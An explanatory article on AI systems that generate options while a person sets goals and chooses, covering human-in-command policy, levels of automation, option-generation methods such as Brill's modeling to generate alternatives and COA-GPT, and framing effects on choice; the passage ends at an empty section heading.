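# AI as adviser: systems that generate options while a person sets the goal and chooses the action

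## What it means for a machine to advise and a person to command

Some AI systems advise without acting: they take a goal from a person, work out a few ways of reaching it and leave the choice to that person. The options may be medical treatments or plans for moving troops. A route planner is an everyday example. A driver enters an address and asks for the quickest way there. The software searches the road network, discards nearly all the routes it finds and displays three, each with a travel time and distance. The driver picks the second because it avoids a junction she dislikes.

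That exchange has three steps:

1. The person states a goal.
2. The machine generates options.
3. The person chooses one and acts on it.

The machine in step 2 is the *adviser*, which generates and analyses options but does not act on them. The three routes are the *option set*, the alternatives that the adviser shows the person for one decision. The driver controls the first and last steps, an arrangement called *human-in-command*. But in step 3 she can choose only from the routes shown on the screen in step 2, unless she knows the roads well enough to think of a fourth.

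### Two meanings of "human-in-command"

Engineers had the idea before European policymakers took up the phrase. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an encyclopaedia entry for petroleum engineers, lists the principles from C. E. Billings's 1997 book on aviation automation. One is that automation should not remove operators from their command role. Billings was thinking of pilots, who have a particular aircraft to fly.

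The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil-society groups, meant something broader by human command. On 31 May 2017 it adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion written on its own initiative. The Polish text in the EU's Official Journal, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), records 159 votes for, 3 against and 14 abstentions. Catelijne Muller, the opinion's Dutch rapporteur, called for people to keep control over machines at all times. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, she went beyond technical control and wanted people in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including whether they want AI to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions at all.

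Muller's claim is about society, and command in that sense can exist without the driver's kind of command, or the other way around. A hospital board that refuses to let software rank transplant patients exercises command in Muller's sense, though no operator is sitting at a screen. A delivery driver who picks freely among three routes has command over the trip, though she may have had no say in whether her employer installed the planner or in what else it records about her. From here on, "human-in-command" is used in the narrower sense that the operator sets the goal and chooses the action.

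Muller herself did not always use the words in the wide sense. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports a scheme of hers in which the degree of risk determines who decides. People should make high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's assistance. A machine may make other decisions, provided that a human can explain its "reasons". She said the second case required a human "in command", and did not use the phrase for the first, where the machine is at most an adviser. The wide sense nonetheless remained the committee's official one, and the EESC (2019) restated it in a position paper that January.

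By then the phrase was on its way into the EU's own guidance. In March 2018 the European Commission announced a group of experts on AI, and Muller told EU Reporter that the plan fully took on board the requests in the 2017 opinion. The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and delivered a revised text in March 2019, as the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts. The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. Their first requirement is human agency and oversight, and they name three ways of securing it:

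- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- Human-on-the-loop: a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, its social effects included, and decide when and how to use it in a particular situation.

The words "in a particular situation" move the third of these partway from society to the operator, since they cover a decision to leave the system switched off today or to overrule it. The EESC also moved toward the operator in *Human-centric artificial intelligence*, its October 2019 response to the Commission, where it insisted that people must remain free to decide differently from the AI system, much as the driver can when choosing among her three routes.

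The guidelines may not cover AI advisers at all. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* objects that they define AI as a system that acts in the physical or digital world, whereas a statistical model that assists a decision-maker does not act. The objection is right on a literal reading, and it shows how easily an adviser is overlooked, because attention goes to the person who takes the action.

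### Levels and stages of automation

To say exactly how much the machine does in step 2, researchers mostly use a scale that is older than any of this policy. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Engineers at the time tended to treat a system as either automated or not. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in between and at the ends. The best-known wording dates from 2000, when Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the list:

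| Level | What the computer does | Options the person sees before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | **All** |
| 3 | Narrows the set down to a few | **A few** |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | **One** |
| 5 | Carries out that suggestion if the person approves | One |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | One |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | None |
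| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | None |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | None |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | None |

The 1978 original differs slightly at its lowest levels, where, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the person does all the work until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. That suits an underwater arm, which a person has to operate through a machine anyway.

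The route planner sits at level 3. Level 2 is useless for most real problems, even though it seems to leave the driver freer, because the list of options is too long to choose from. On a street grid of ten blocks by ten, there are 184,756 equally short ways from one corner to the opposite one. Somebody or something has to shorten the list, which is probably why level 3 is so common. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorted 36 papers on software in which a person and an automated agent explore data together, and found that 20 of the systems offer a few options. Only five of the ten levels appeared. A level describes a function, so one product can work at several levels. One system in the review worked at two, with a main module that suggests several chart designs and a simplified one that recommends a single next step.

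Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also added a second dimension. They divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

1. Information acquisition: sensing and recording the data. For the planner, this means traffic speeds and road closures.
2. Information analysis: drawing inferences from the data, such as how long each stretch of road will take at five o'clock.
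3. Decision and action selection: selecting from among the alternatives.
4. Action implementation: carrying out the choice. Here, driving.

An adviser does most of the first two stages and none of the fourth. The third is harder to assign because it combines two jobs that an adviser separates, drawing up the alternatives and choosing one. From level 2 to level 4, the machine does more and more of the work of drawing up alternatives, while the choice formally stays with the person.

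In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman calls the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" because it suggests that every gain in automation reduces human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and wants designers to aim high on both. The route planner partly supports his view. A driver with three good routes and their travel times commands her journey better than one with a paper map, although the machine does far more of the work. But the control axis provides no way to tell whether her control is real or only looks high because she presses the final button.

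Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models of levels and stages may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in practice. Sheridan might not have objected much. When his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* addresses the criticism that the levels give designers no guidance, it says that the 1978 report was never meant to give any. The scale is sensibly used as a vocabulary for specifying who does what, with experiments needed to find out how well the person then chooses.

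### What an adviser is not

Three kinds of system look like advisers from a distance.

A traffic map that colours congested roads red only displays information. It can strongly influence the driver, but she has to work out the routes herself. An adviser proposes complete actions that she could take without changing them.

A route planner that shows only one route makes a recommendation. The driver can accept or refuse it, but she can't choose among routes, and if she refuses, the planner has given her no alternative. She also has no second route to compare it with, so if it takes 40 minutes, she can't tell whether that is good. Seeing a 35-minute route as well would show her that the first isn't the fastest.

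A level 6 system acts unless someone vetoes it. The easiest way to recognise one is to check what happens when the person does nothing. An adviser takes no action, but a veto system goes ahead whether the operator consented or was just distracted.

A person can be in command even when the system that advises them also carries out the action. A self-driving car could offer three routes, wait for the passenger to pick one and then drive it. The car's software acts as an adviser until the passenger picks and as an executor afterwards. The passenger is in command of the route as long as the car waits for that choice.

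It also matters who can switch a system from one kind to another. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) distinguishes *adaptable* automation, whose settings the human changes, from *adaptive* automation, which changes its own behaviour in response to a measured quantity such as traffic density. Sheridan reported that aviation then used very little adaptive automation. If an adaptive adviser started acting unless vetoed whenever its operator looked busy, it would take away her command when she was least likely to notice.

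### Two hard cases

Suppose the planner shows three routes and labels the first "recommended". Different versions of the scale classify this differently. The ten-level list has no level that combines the two, since showing three routes belongs at level 3 and making a single suggestion belongs at level 4. Sheridan's own nine-level version of 2014 has a level at which the computer "prioritizes" alternatives, just below the level at which it recommends one way to do the task. The eight-level version in PetroWiki fits best because it has a level at which the computer suggests options and proposes one of them.

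The labelled list still seems to count as advice if the driver can inspect and choose the other two routes as easily as the first. If she has to open a menu to see them, the planner is in practice recommending one route. If it starts the labelled route automatically after a ten-second countdown, it is a veto system, whatever else the screen shows. Even with a fair layout, a driver may still glance at the label and tap, treating a level 3 display as if it were level 4.

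In the second case there is no label, but the second route crosses a bridge that closed last year and the third takes nine hours for a one-hour trip. The screen shows three routes, but a route should count as an option only if an informed person with the driver's goal might reasonably choose it. By that test, the planner makes a single recommendation. Applying the test takes some judgement, since a tourist might want the nine-hour route. A short list is not always a fault. If an island has one road, the planner should show one route and note that no other exists.

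The harm the padded list does depends on what else the driver may do. With an *open option set*, she may ignore the options, amend them or add her own, so she loses a few seconds to the two useless routes and perhaps some faith in the planner. With a *binding option set*, she must choose one of the options. If two of the three are unusable, she is in effect ordered to take the third, although it will be recorded as her choice.

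### When the pair does badly, and when it does well

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. For example, a driver might follow a route planner's first suggestion past a "road flooded" sign, or never think about floods because the planner showed no warning.

*Brittleness* is poor performance in situations that a system's designers did not anticipate. J. C. R. Licklider described an early form of it in his 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. The programmer had to foresee every alternative, and when an unforeseen one arose, the whole process halted until someone extended the program. The operator could at least see from the halt that something was wrong. A route planner with no data on a flood gives no such warning. It displays three routes as usual, and if all three run through the water, the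 user cannot find a safe one by comparing them carefully.

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a driver on her own finds the best route on 60 trips in 100, a route planner's top choice is best on 80, and the driver using the planner finds the best route on 75. The planner has helped her, but the pair is not complementary, because she would have done better by taking its top choice every time.

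## From a stated goal to a short list of options

Software can compare routes only on things it can count, such as travel time. A request for the quickest way to an address therefore gives a route planner almost all the information it needs. If a driver asks for "a good way to get to the hospital" instead, someone has to express "good" in numbers. The designer has usually done this long before the driver asks.

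### Objectives, constraints and weights

An *objective function* is a formula that gives every candidate a score. For a route planner, the score can be the travel time in minutes, where lower is better. *Constraints* are conditions that every candidate must meet. For example, every road on the route must be open to cars, and must be toll-free if the driver has chosen to avoid tolls. When two things matter, the designer can multiply each by a *weight* and add the results. A planner that minimises minutes plus twice the toll in pounds will choose a route with a one-pound toll over a free one if it saves more than two minutes.

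Weights look like technical settings, but they contain judgements about what is worth giving up for what. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, describe a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that works out where a battalion should place its platoons to stop an advancing enemy. It simulates the battle for each placement and computes

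$$X = R_1 + 0.2\,(B_0 - B_1) - 0.1\,(R_0 - R_1)$$

Here $R$ is the fighting strength of the enemy ("red") and $B$ that of the program's own side ("blue"). The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the battle. A lower $X$ is better. The first term is the enemy strength that survives and could break through, the second penalises blue losses and the third gives credit for red losses. Since the starting strengths are the same for every placement, minimising $X$ means minimising $1.1R_1 - 0.2B_1$. The program will therefore give up to 5.5 units of blue strength to remove one more unit of red.

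Schubert and colleagues state the order of priority behind the formula: stop the breakthrough, then save blue forces, then destroy red ones. They don't argue for the specific values 0.2 and 0.1. A commander with no reserves might want to trade these goals off very differently, but she would have to read the formula to know that it had already set a trade-off.

### What people forget to ask for

A designer could instead ask users to list everything that matters to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three experiments on how complete such lists are. In the first, they asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and write down every objective relevant to the choice. The students then read a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and marked which of the ticked ones they had already written down in some form. The ticked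 objectives they left unmarked were ones they recognised as mattering to them but had not thought of.

The second experiment repeated this with executive MBA students, who ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. The third involved students who still had to choose a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through, before they sent in their lists.

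| Experiment | Usable participants | Relevant objectives listed unaided (average) | Relevant objectives only recognised (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranking a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later said mattered, including important ones. In the second experiment, 35 per cent of participants had failed to write down the objective they later ranked first. In the third, participants rated importance from 1 to 9 and gave the objectives they had listed themselves an average of 7.4 and the ones they had missed 6.8.

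Bond and colleagues partly checked whether people may agree that everything on a long list matters simply because ticking a box is easy. In the third experiment, they added an objective that no participant had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees, to the list for rating. It scored only 2.9. The matching also erred in the participants' favour. One participant counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as already covering good networking contacts.

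Their business case is weaker evidence. Ralph Keeney had interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, part of a large maker of disc drives, and pooled their answers into 39 objectives. The average executive had named 36 per cent of them. But almost anyone would look forgetful when compared with a pooled list, and the executives endorsed the list as a group, which doesn't show that each of them cared about every item.

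Bond and colleagues also concede that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. Forgetting an objective does no harm if the options don't differ on it. Still, a designer who wants fuller answers can get them with fairly little effort. A follow-up paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Challenging them to do better also worked if it came with a warning that important objectives were missing. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

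A different response is that nobody needs a complete list at the start, because people discover what they want by looking at options. A driver who forgot to mention that she hates tunnels will remember when she sees a route through one. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, a 1982 paper on public planning, builds a method on this idea. Some issues that matter in a plan are hard to quantify, and others are unknown to the planners or never mentioned by the people who decide. Looking at a few very different plans can reveal these issues and prompt someone to invent a better plan. Bond and colleagues similarly suggest trying alternatives out, for example by hiring a temporary employee first.

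This seems right but incomplete, because it depends heavily on which options are on the list. If every route on the screen crosses the same bridge, comparing them gives the driver no reason to consider avoiding it. The options have to differ in ways the designer did not think to model, and whether they do depends on how the software generates them.

### The best few by score

Suppose five routes cross a river to the hospital. Routes A, B and C share one bridge, while D and E each have their own bridge and share no road with any other route. The driver loses 300 minutes if a road on her route closes.

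| Route | Minutes if open | Chance of closure | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 130 |
| B | 102 | 10% | 132 |
| C | 103 | 11% | 136 |
| D | 115 | 2% | 121 |
| E | 125 | 3% | 134 |

The last column adds the average delay from closures to the time on open roads. For A, that is 100 + 0.10 × 300 = 130.

The simplest way to make a list is to score every candidate, sort the scores and display the best *k*. If *k* is 3 and the score is travel time on open roads, the driver sees A, B and C. She picks A, which has an expected time of 130 minutes and is the best of the three with or without closures. Route D has an expected time of 121 minutes, so she loses nine minutes because the planner left it off the list. If the shared bridge closes, B and C won't help her either.

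Near-copies are a general problem with this method, because a small change to the best candidate usually produces another good one. Schubert and colleagues found that many of the best placements in their program could look alike. Decades earlier, *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) described a 1978 attempt in sewage-works planning that tended to produce too many alternatives, most of them not significantly different.

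The designer could fix this list by scoring routes on expected time, which would rank D first, then A and B, but she would need to have thought of closures and have data on them. A varied list gives some protection against whatever the designer has forgotten.

### The Pareto frontier

If the designer has thought of both speed and closures but doesn't know how much a particular driver minds a closure, she can avoid choosing a weight. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier*, or noninferior set, consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates.

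Of the five routes, only A and D are on the short list. B is slower than A and just as likely to close, and C is slower and more likely to close, so A dominates both. D dominates E in the same way. The driver can now choose between the fastest route and the most reliable one without reading through near-copies.

With five routes a computer can simply compare every pair. With millions, it has to find frontier points by solving a series of smaller problems, and there are two common ways to do that:

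- **Vary the weight.** Let $w$ be the number of minutes that a closure costs. A scores $100 + 0.10w$ and D scores $115 + 0.02w$. The two are equal when $w = 187.5$, so a planner that tries weights below and above that figure will find first A and then D.
- **Vary a limit.** The planner looks for the fastest route with at most a 10 per cent chance of closure, which is A, and then for the fastest with at most 5 per cent, which is D.

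Limits are safer than weights because weights can miss parts of the frontier. Suppose a sixth route took 110 minutes and had a 7 per cent chance of closure. No other route would dominate it, since it is safer than A and faster than D. But it would beat A only if a closure counted as more than about 333 minutes, and D only if a closure counted as less than 100, so no single weight would select it. Choosing the fastest route with at most an 8 per cent chance of closure would select it.

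Chang and colleagues list drawbacks of relying on the frontier. Someone must express every objective mathematically, which isn't always possible. With many more than two objectives, computing the whole frontier may be impractical. Neighbouring points on it are often much the same plan, so near-copies can reappear among the options.

A missing objective creates a deeper difficulty. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), the civil engineer E. Downey Brill points out that the best plan may then lie in the dominated region, which a frontier search discards. Suppose that the driver is towing a caravan and that E is the only route without a steep hill. She might prefer E, but a planner with no data on hills will discard it because D is faster and safer. This is probably common, because people forget to mention so many of their objectives.

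### Near-optimal but different

Brill's answer was to accept a slightly worse score in exchange for variety. The general approach is called *modeling to generate alternatives*, and his method for it, *Hop, Skip, Jump*, works as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary problem and note the lowest possible cost, $c^*$.
2. Decide how much extra cost is acceptable. This is the *slack*, $a$.
3. Among all solutions that cost no more than $c^* + a$, find the one that reuses as little as possible of the first solution.
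4. Repeat step 3, each time avoiding everything that any earlier solution used, until there are enough alternatives or no new ones appear.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\min_x \sum_{b \in K} x_b \quad \text{subject to} \quad c\,x \le c^* + a \quad \text{and the original constraints}$$

The vector $x$ describes a solution, $c$ holds the cost of each of its parts, and $K$ is the set of parts that earlier solutions used. For the route planner, $x_b$ is 1 if a route uses road $b$ and 0 if it doesn't, cost is travel time on open roads, and the sum counts the roads that the new route shares with earlier ones. The original objective is now a constraint, and the computer minimises the new solution's overlap with earlier ones.

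With a slack of 15 per cent, the planner may consider any route of up to 115 minutes. It lists A first, then D, because D shares no road with A. E is too slow to qualify, so the third option is B or C, whichever overlaps less with A. With a slack of 25 per cent, E qualifies and the list becomes A, D and E, which covers all three bridges.

Chang and colleagues discuss an earlier method for choosing facility sites that measured only how far each alternative was from the best solution. The alternatives could all be far from it and still be close to one another. Hop, Skip, Jump avoids this in step 4 by adding each new solution to the set $K$.

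The system still needs a definition of "different", and the choice isn't obvious. In Chang and colleagues' sewage test problem, some variables recorded whether a treatment plant stood at a site and others recorded its capacity. Adding the two kinds together requires a scaling factor, which depends on whether location or capacity matters more. A planner would find that hard to judge before seeing any alternatives, so Chang and colleagues suggest using one kind at a time. The driver's route planner has the same problem. Routes A and B might differ in twenty side streets and share only the bridge. They are very different by a count of roads, but a flood that closed the bridge would block both.

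Chang and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need to measure how much plans differ while it searches. The computer picks some variables at random and makes their total as large as possible within the same cost limit. Each run changes the plan in an arbitrary way, and they valued the method because it can produce unexpected plans.

Energy planners have since adopted the general approach. *G-ORACLE* (2026), which presents a faster way of exploring low-cost energy systems, calls it widely used in the field. It also cites Evelina Trutnevyte's finding that Switzerland's electricity system had developed along a path far from the cheapest one. The Swiss may have cared about things that cost models omit, or they may have planned badly or misjudged future prices. In any of these cases, a planner who had seen only the cheapest system would have had a poor idea of how the real one would develop.

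How much slack to allow is a matter of judgement. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), which applies Brill's method to switching lines in a power grid, notes that more slack lets the search explore more but may lead to worse solutions. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of importing fuels made with electricity, sets the slack at 10 per cent of the lowest cost. It maps the whole region within that limit, because a handful of alternatives might omit important ones. An analyst can work with such a map, but somebody would still have to reduce it to three routes for a driver.

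### Simulating thousands of plans and grouping them

Another approach is to generate a great many good plans first and remove the near-copies afterwards. The Swedish battalion program does this. Its test scenario is set on Rådmansö, a peninsula north of Stockholm, with 14 places where fighting could occur. Sixteen platoons can occupy them in $14^{16}$ ways, or about two quintillion, so the program has to sample:

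1. It begins with 256 placements that a statistical design spreads across the possibilities.
2. It simulates the battle for each one, taking the losses in each clash from US Army tables, and computes the score $X$.
3. It creates new placements from the better existing ones, either by moving a single platoon or by combining two placements.
4. It keeps the best 256 and continues until the top 40 have stopped changing for 17 rounds.

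For ten platoons, this takes about 4,500 simulated placements and under eight minutes on twelve processor cores.

The program could then display the winner alone. Schubert and colleagues reject that because a commander who cannot use her own expertise might end up ignoring the system. Showing the top of the ranking would give her near-copies. So the program groups similar placements and displays the best one from each group. It measures how far apart two placements are by

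$$d = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{n}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\Delta X}{\Delta X_{\max}}\right)$$

where $s$ of the $n$ platoons are in different places, $\Delta X$ is the gap between the two scores and $\Delta X_{\max}$ is the largest such gap. If two of seven platoons differ and the scores are a tenth of the full range apart, $d = 1 - \frac{5}{7} \times 0.9$, or about 0.36. Including the score separates placements that look almost the same but end differently, as when moving one platoon turns a victory into a defeat.

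With seven platoons, the program found 51 groups of placements, and only two contained a placement that stopped the enemy. The display for that case still shows ten groups. Colours mark which side wins, so a commander can see that eight of the ten options lose. Those eight are useful only if she just wants to delay the enemy.

The options also all rest on the same assumptions, because grouping produces variety only in what the model includes. The simulated enemy keeps to fixed roads whatever the defenders do, and the model leaves out terrain and weather. If a real enemy turned off the road, placements from ten different groups could all fail.

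### Language models that draft plans

A large language model can skip the formulas and work from a goal in ordinary words. Militaries are interested because their staffs already prepare alternatives by hand. A *course of action* is the military term for one candidate plan put to a commander. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a system from the US Army's research laboratory that drafts such plans in seconds:

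1. The commander supplies the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, as text or as text with a map image.
2. The software adds standing instructions. These include extracts from military doctrine, such as the forms of manoeuvre, and the two commands that a unit can receive: move to a point while fighting anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
3. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, returns plans. Each has a name, a summary of its strategy and a command for every friendly unit.
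4. The commander picks a plan, asks for changes in plain language and approves the result.
5. A simulator plays the plan out and reports how it did.

The instructions tell the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and "distinguishable", meaning significantly different from the others. The last requirement is the counterpart of Brill's formula, but it is only a request, and Goecks and Waytowich describe no step that measures whether the plans really differ. Two plans could have different names and summaries but still send most of the units over the same bridge.

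They tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in a scenario in which a friendly force has to cross a river and seize an objective on the other side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 points for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge. This is another set of weights, and it treats the loss of one friendly unit as equal to the destruction of one enemy unit. They generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

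On average, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, who steered the units with mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. Without any human feedback, the text-only version also outscored earlier AI systems on average, but it lost more friendly units than they did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because COA-GPT gives each unit one order at the start and cannot adjust it later.

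The human feedback in the test consisted of the same two scripted instructions every time. The second was to send only the scout to one bridge, split the other ground forces into two groups and direct them at the enemy's artillery. That is already much of a plan, so some of the improvement after feedback came from whoever wrote the script.

More importantly for an adviser, the prompt asked for a single course of action, so the experiment did not test whether several plans from the model would differ in useful ways or whether a commander would choose well among them. It showed that a language model could draft a workable plan against a computer opponent that mostly defended fixed positions. Goecks and Waytowich list offering commanders multiple options as future work.

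By July 2026 the system had reached Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large US Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. DVIDS, the US military's media service, still called it an experimental platform and reported no test results. Researchers can now swap its components, so figures obtained with a 2023 version of GPT-4 are a poor guide to its current performance. Amar Marathe, the programme's manager, said that a major scientific hurdle is communicating intent to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems. The new interface lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as type, which may help a commander show where she wants her forces to go but won't remind her of an objective she has forgotten.

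It is also unclear how to score a list of plans from a language model. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) outline a system for the Brazilian armed forces that would propose alternative routes for troops and supplies, with the advantages and risks of each. They have not built it, but they suggest judging its recommendations against courses of action that experts have defined. This comparison would show whether the system misses obvious plans. It would also count a good plan as a mistake if no expert had thought of it, even though finding such plans is one of the main reasons to want a machine's help.

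### How the slack decides what the driver sees

Go back to the five routes, and suppose that the planner uses Brill's approach. The designer has to enter one number for the slack:

| Slack | Longest time allowed (minutes) | Routes the planner can show |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | A |
| 10% | 110 | A, B, C |
| 15% | 115 | A, B, C, D |
| 25% | 125 | A, B, C, D, E |

Route D has the lowest expected time in every row, but the driver cannot see it at 10 per cent, the figure in the study of fuel imports, or even at 14 per cent. Whether the best route is among her choices depends on a technical parameter that she didn't set and probably doesn't know exists.

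The other methods also have parameters that affect which options the person sees. Raising *k* from 3 to 4 would have added D to the simple ranking. D appears on the Pareto frontier only if the designer made closures an objective. In the battalion program, the threshold for grouping two placements can merge a distinctive plan into a cluster named after another plan. The wording of a language model's prompt has a similar but less predictable effect.

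Setting the slack very high would not solve this, because in a real road network the list would again be too long to choose from. The designer also cannot work out the right figure from the travel times. It is 15 per cent here only because of how often the bridges close, which this planner leaves out. If the option set is open, a driver who knows about D's bridge can add the route herself. Any other driver sees three routes within three minutes of each other and cannot tell that a safer one was left out for exceeding the cutoff by five minutes.

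## How the way options are shown changes what people choose

Suppose the slack is large enough for route D to appear on the screen, but the driver takes A instead. She loses the same nine minutes as when D was missing, but this time because of her choice rather than the list. This is a *choice loss*, which measures how much worse the chosen option is than the best option shown.

Some choice losses are slips, but others come from the display, which can push many people toward the same option without changing any fact about it. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, give the usual standard that a rational person's preference between two options should not reverse when only the *frame*, the way the options are described, changes. Professionals often fail to meet this standard, although some of the best-known failures have turned out to be smaller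 or stranger than they first seemed.

### The same figures in different words

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients survive, and others how many die.

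| Out of 100 patients | During treatment | By one year | By five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: alive | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Surgery: dead | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation: alive | 100 | 77 | 22 |
| Radiation: dead | 0 | 23 | 78 |

The survival and mortality figures give the same facts: surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than the other treatment does. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, overall, 75 per cent chose surgery when shown the survival figures and 58 per cent when shown the mortality figures. The wording affected physicians as well as patients and students. McNeil and colleagues thought the step from 0 deaths to 10 feels larger than the step from 100 survivors to 90.

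Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much bigger effect: 81 per cent chose surgery when shown the survival figures, and 20 per cent when shown the mortality figures. The effect also appeared among students of medicine and statistics. But Macchi and Zulato also asked the students to explain their choices, and some had misread the numbers. The mortality figures are running totals, so the 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment. One student added them up and got 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths for surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 for radiation, noticed that 108 deaths among 100 patients made no sense, and chose radiation anyway. The true totals are 66 for surgery and 78 for radiation, so the mistake makes surgery look deadlier when radiation actually is. The survival figures are harder to misread this way, because the 68 people alive after a year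 are plainly among the 90 who survived treatment.

In further experiments, Macchi and Zulato replaced the running totals with separate counts that readers could safely add. For surgery, these were 10 deaths during treatment, then 22 more, then 34 more. The difference between the two wordings disappeared. Two earlier attempts with a similar format had produced conflicting results on this point, so misreading may not be the whole explanation.

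A designer can correct a misreading by changing the format, but two other results from McNeil and colleagues don't clearly come from misreading. More people favoured surgery when the treatments were named than when they were anonymous, and more favoured it when the figures gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each date. Reacting to a name isn't clearly a mistake, since it can remind a patient of relevant information, such as what a friend went through after an operation. And a patient who wants to be at her daughter's wedding next spring has good reason to care more about her chance of being alive in a year than about her life expectancy.

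### One more drug on the list

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain wanted more oxycodone, an opioid, and an on-screen alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. The alert showed some physicians one alternative and others two, three or four, which a computer drew at random from a list of similar drugs. Of the physicians shown one alternative, 30.5 per cent switched away from the opioid, compared with 56.4 per cent of those shown two or more.

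For thirty years the best-known study had found the opposite. For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed the case of a patient with chronic hip pain to family physicians in Ontario, 287 of whom took part. When one new drug was available, 72 per cent of the physicians prescribed it, but when two similar drugs were available, only 53 per cent prescribed either, according to the Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*. The difficulty of deciding between the two apparently led some physicians to prescribe neither. Redelmeier and Shafir also found that legislators asked about closing a hospital were more inclined to close none when a second hospital was on the list. The paper had 622 citations by November 2025, according to *More options, more action* (Collins, 2025),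 a blog post by a co-author of the 2025 trial.

The finding from the hip case has not held up well. Roswarski's doctoral thesis, *Human decision-making in medicine*, used the case in a survey of 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. Altinger and colleagues used an updated version as their other case, and the share who added a drug rose from 57.5 per cent with one alternative to 67.8 per cent with two.

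The new trial also has weaknesses. Physicians clicking at random would choose an alternative more often as more were shown, from half the time with one to two-thirds with two and four-fifths with four. However, the share switching away from the opioid hardly changed between two alternatives (55.2 per cent), three (58.8) and four (55.2), so random clicking can't be the main explanation. In addition, 58 per cent of the physicians who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Random assignment rarely produces a gap that large, and the analysis did not adjust for it. The gap seems unlikely to explain a 26-point difference, but it is a reason to want a replication.

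Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians mentally sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and took the larger group as an implicit recommendation. They cite an earlier experiment by David Tannenbaum and others, in which physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when a prescribing menu put those treatments together on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own line. If the same thing happens with routes, a planner that lists A, B and C beside D makes the shared bridge look like the normal choice because near-copies take up three of the four lines.

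### How long a list is too long

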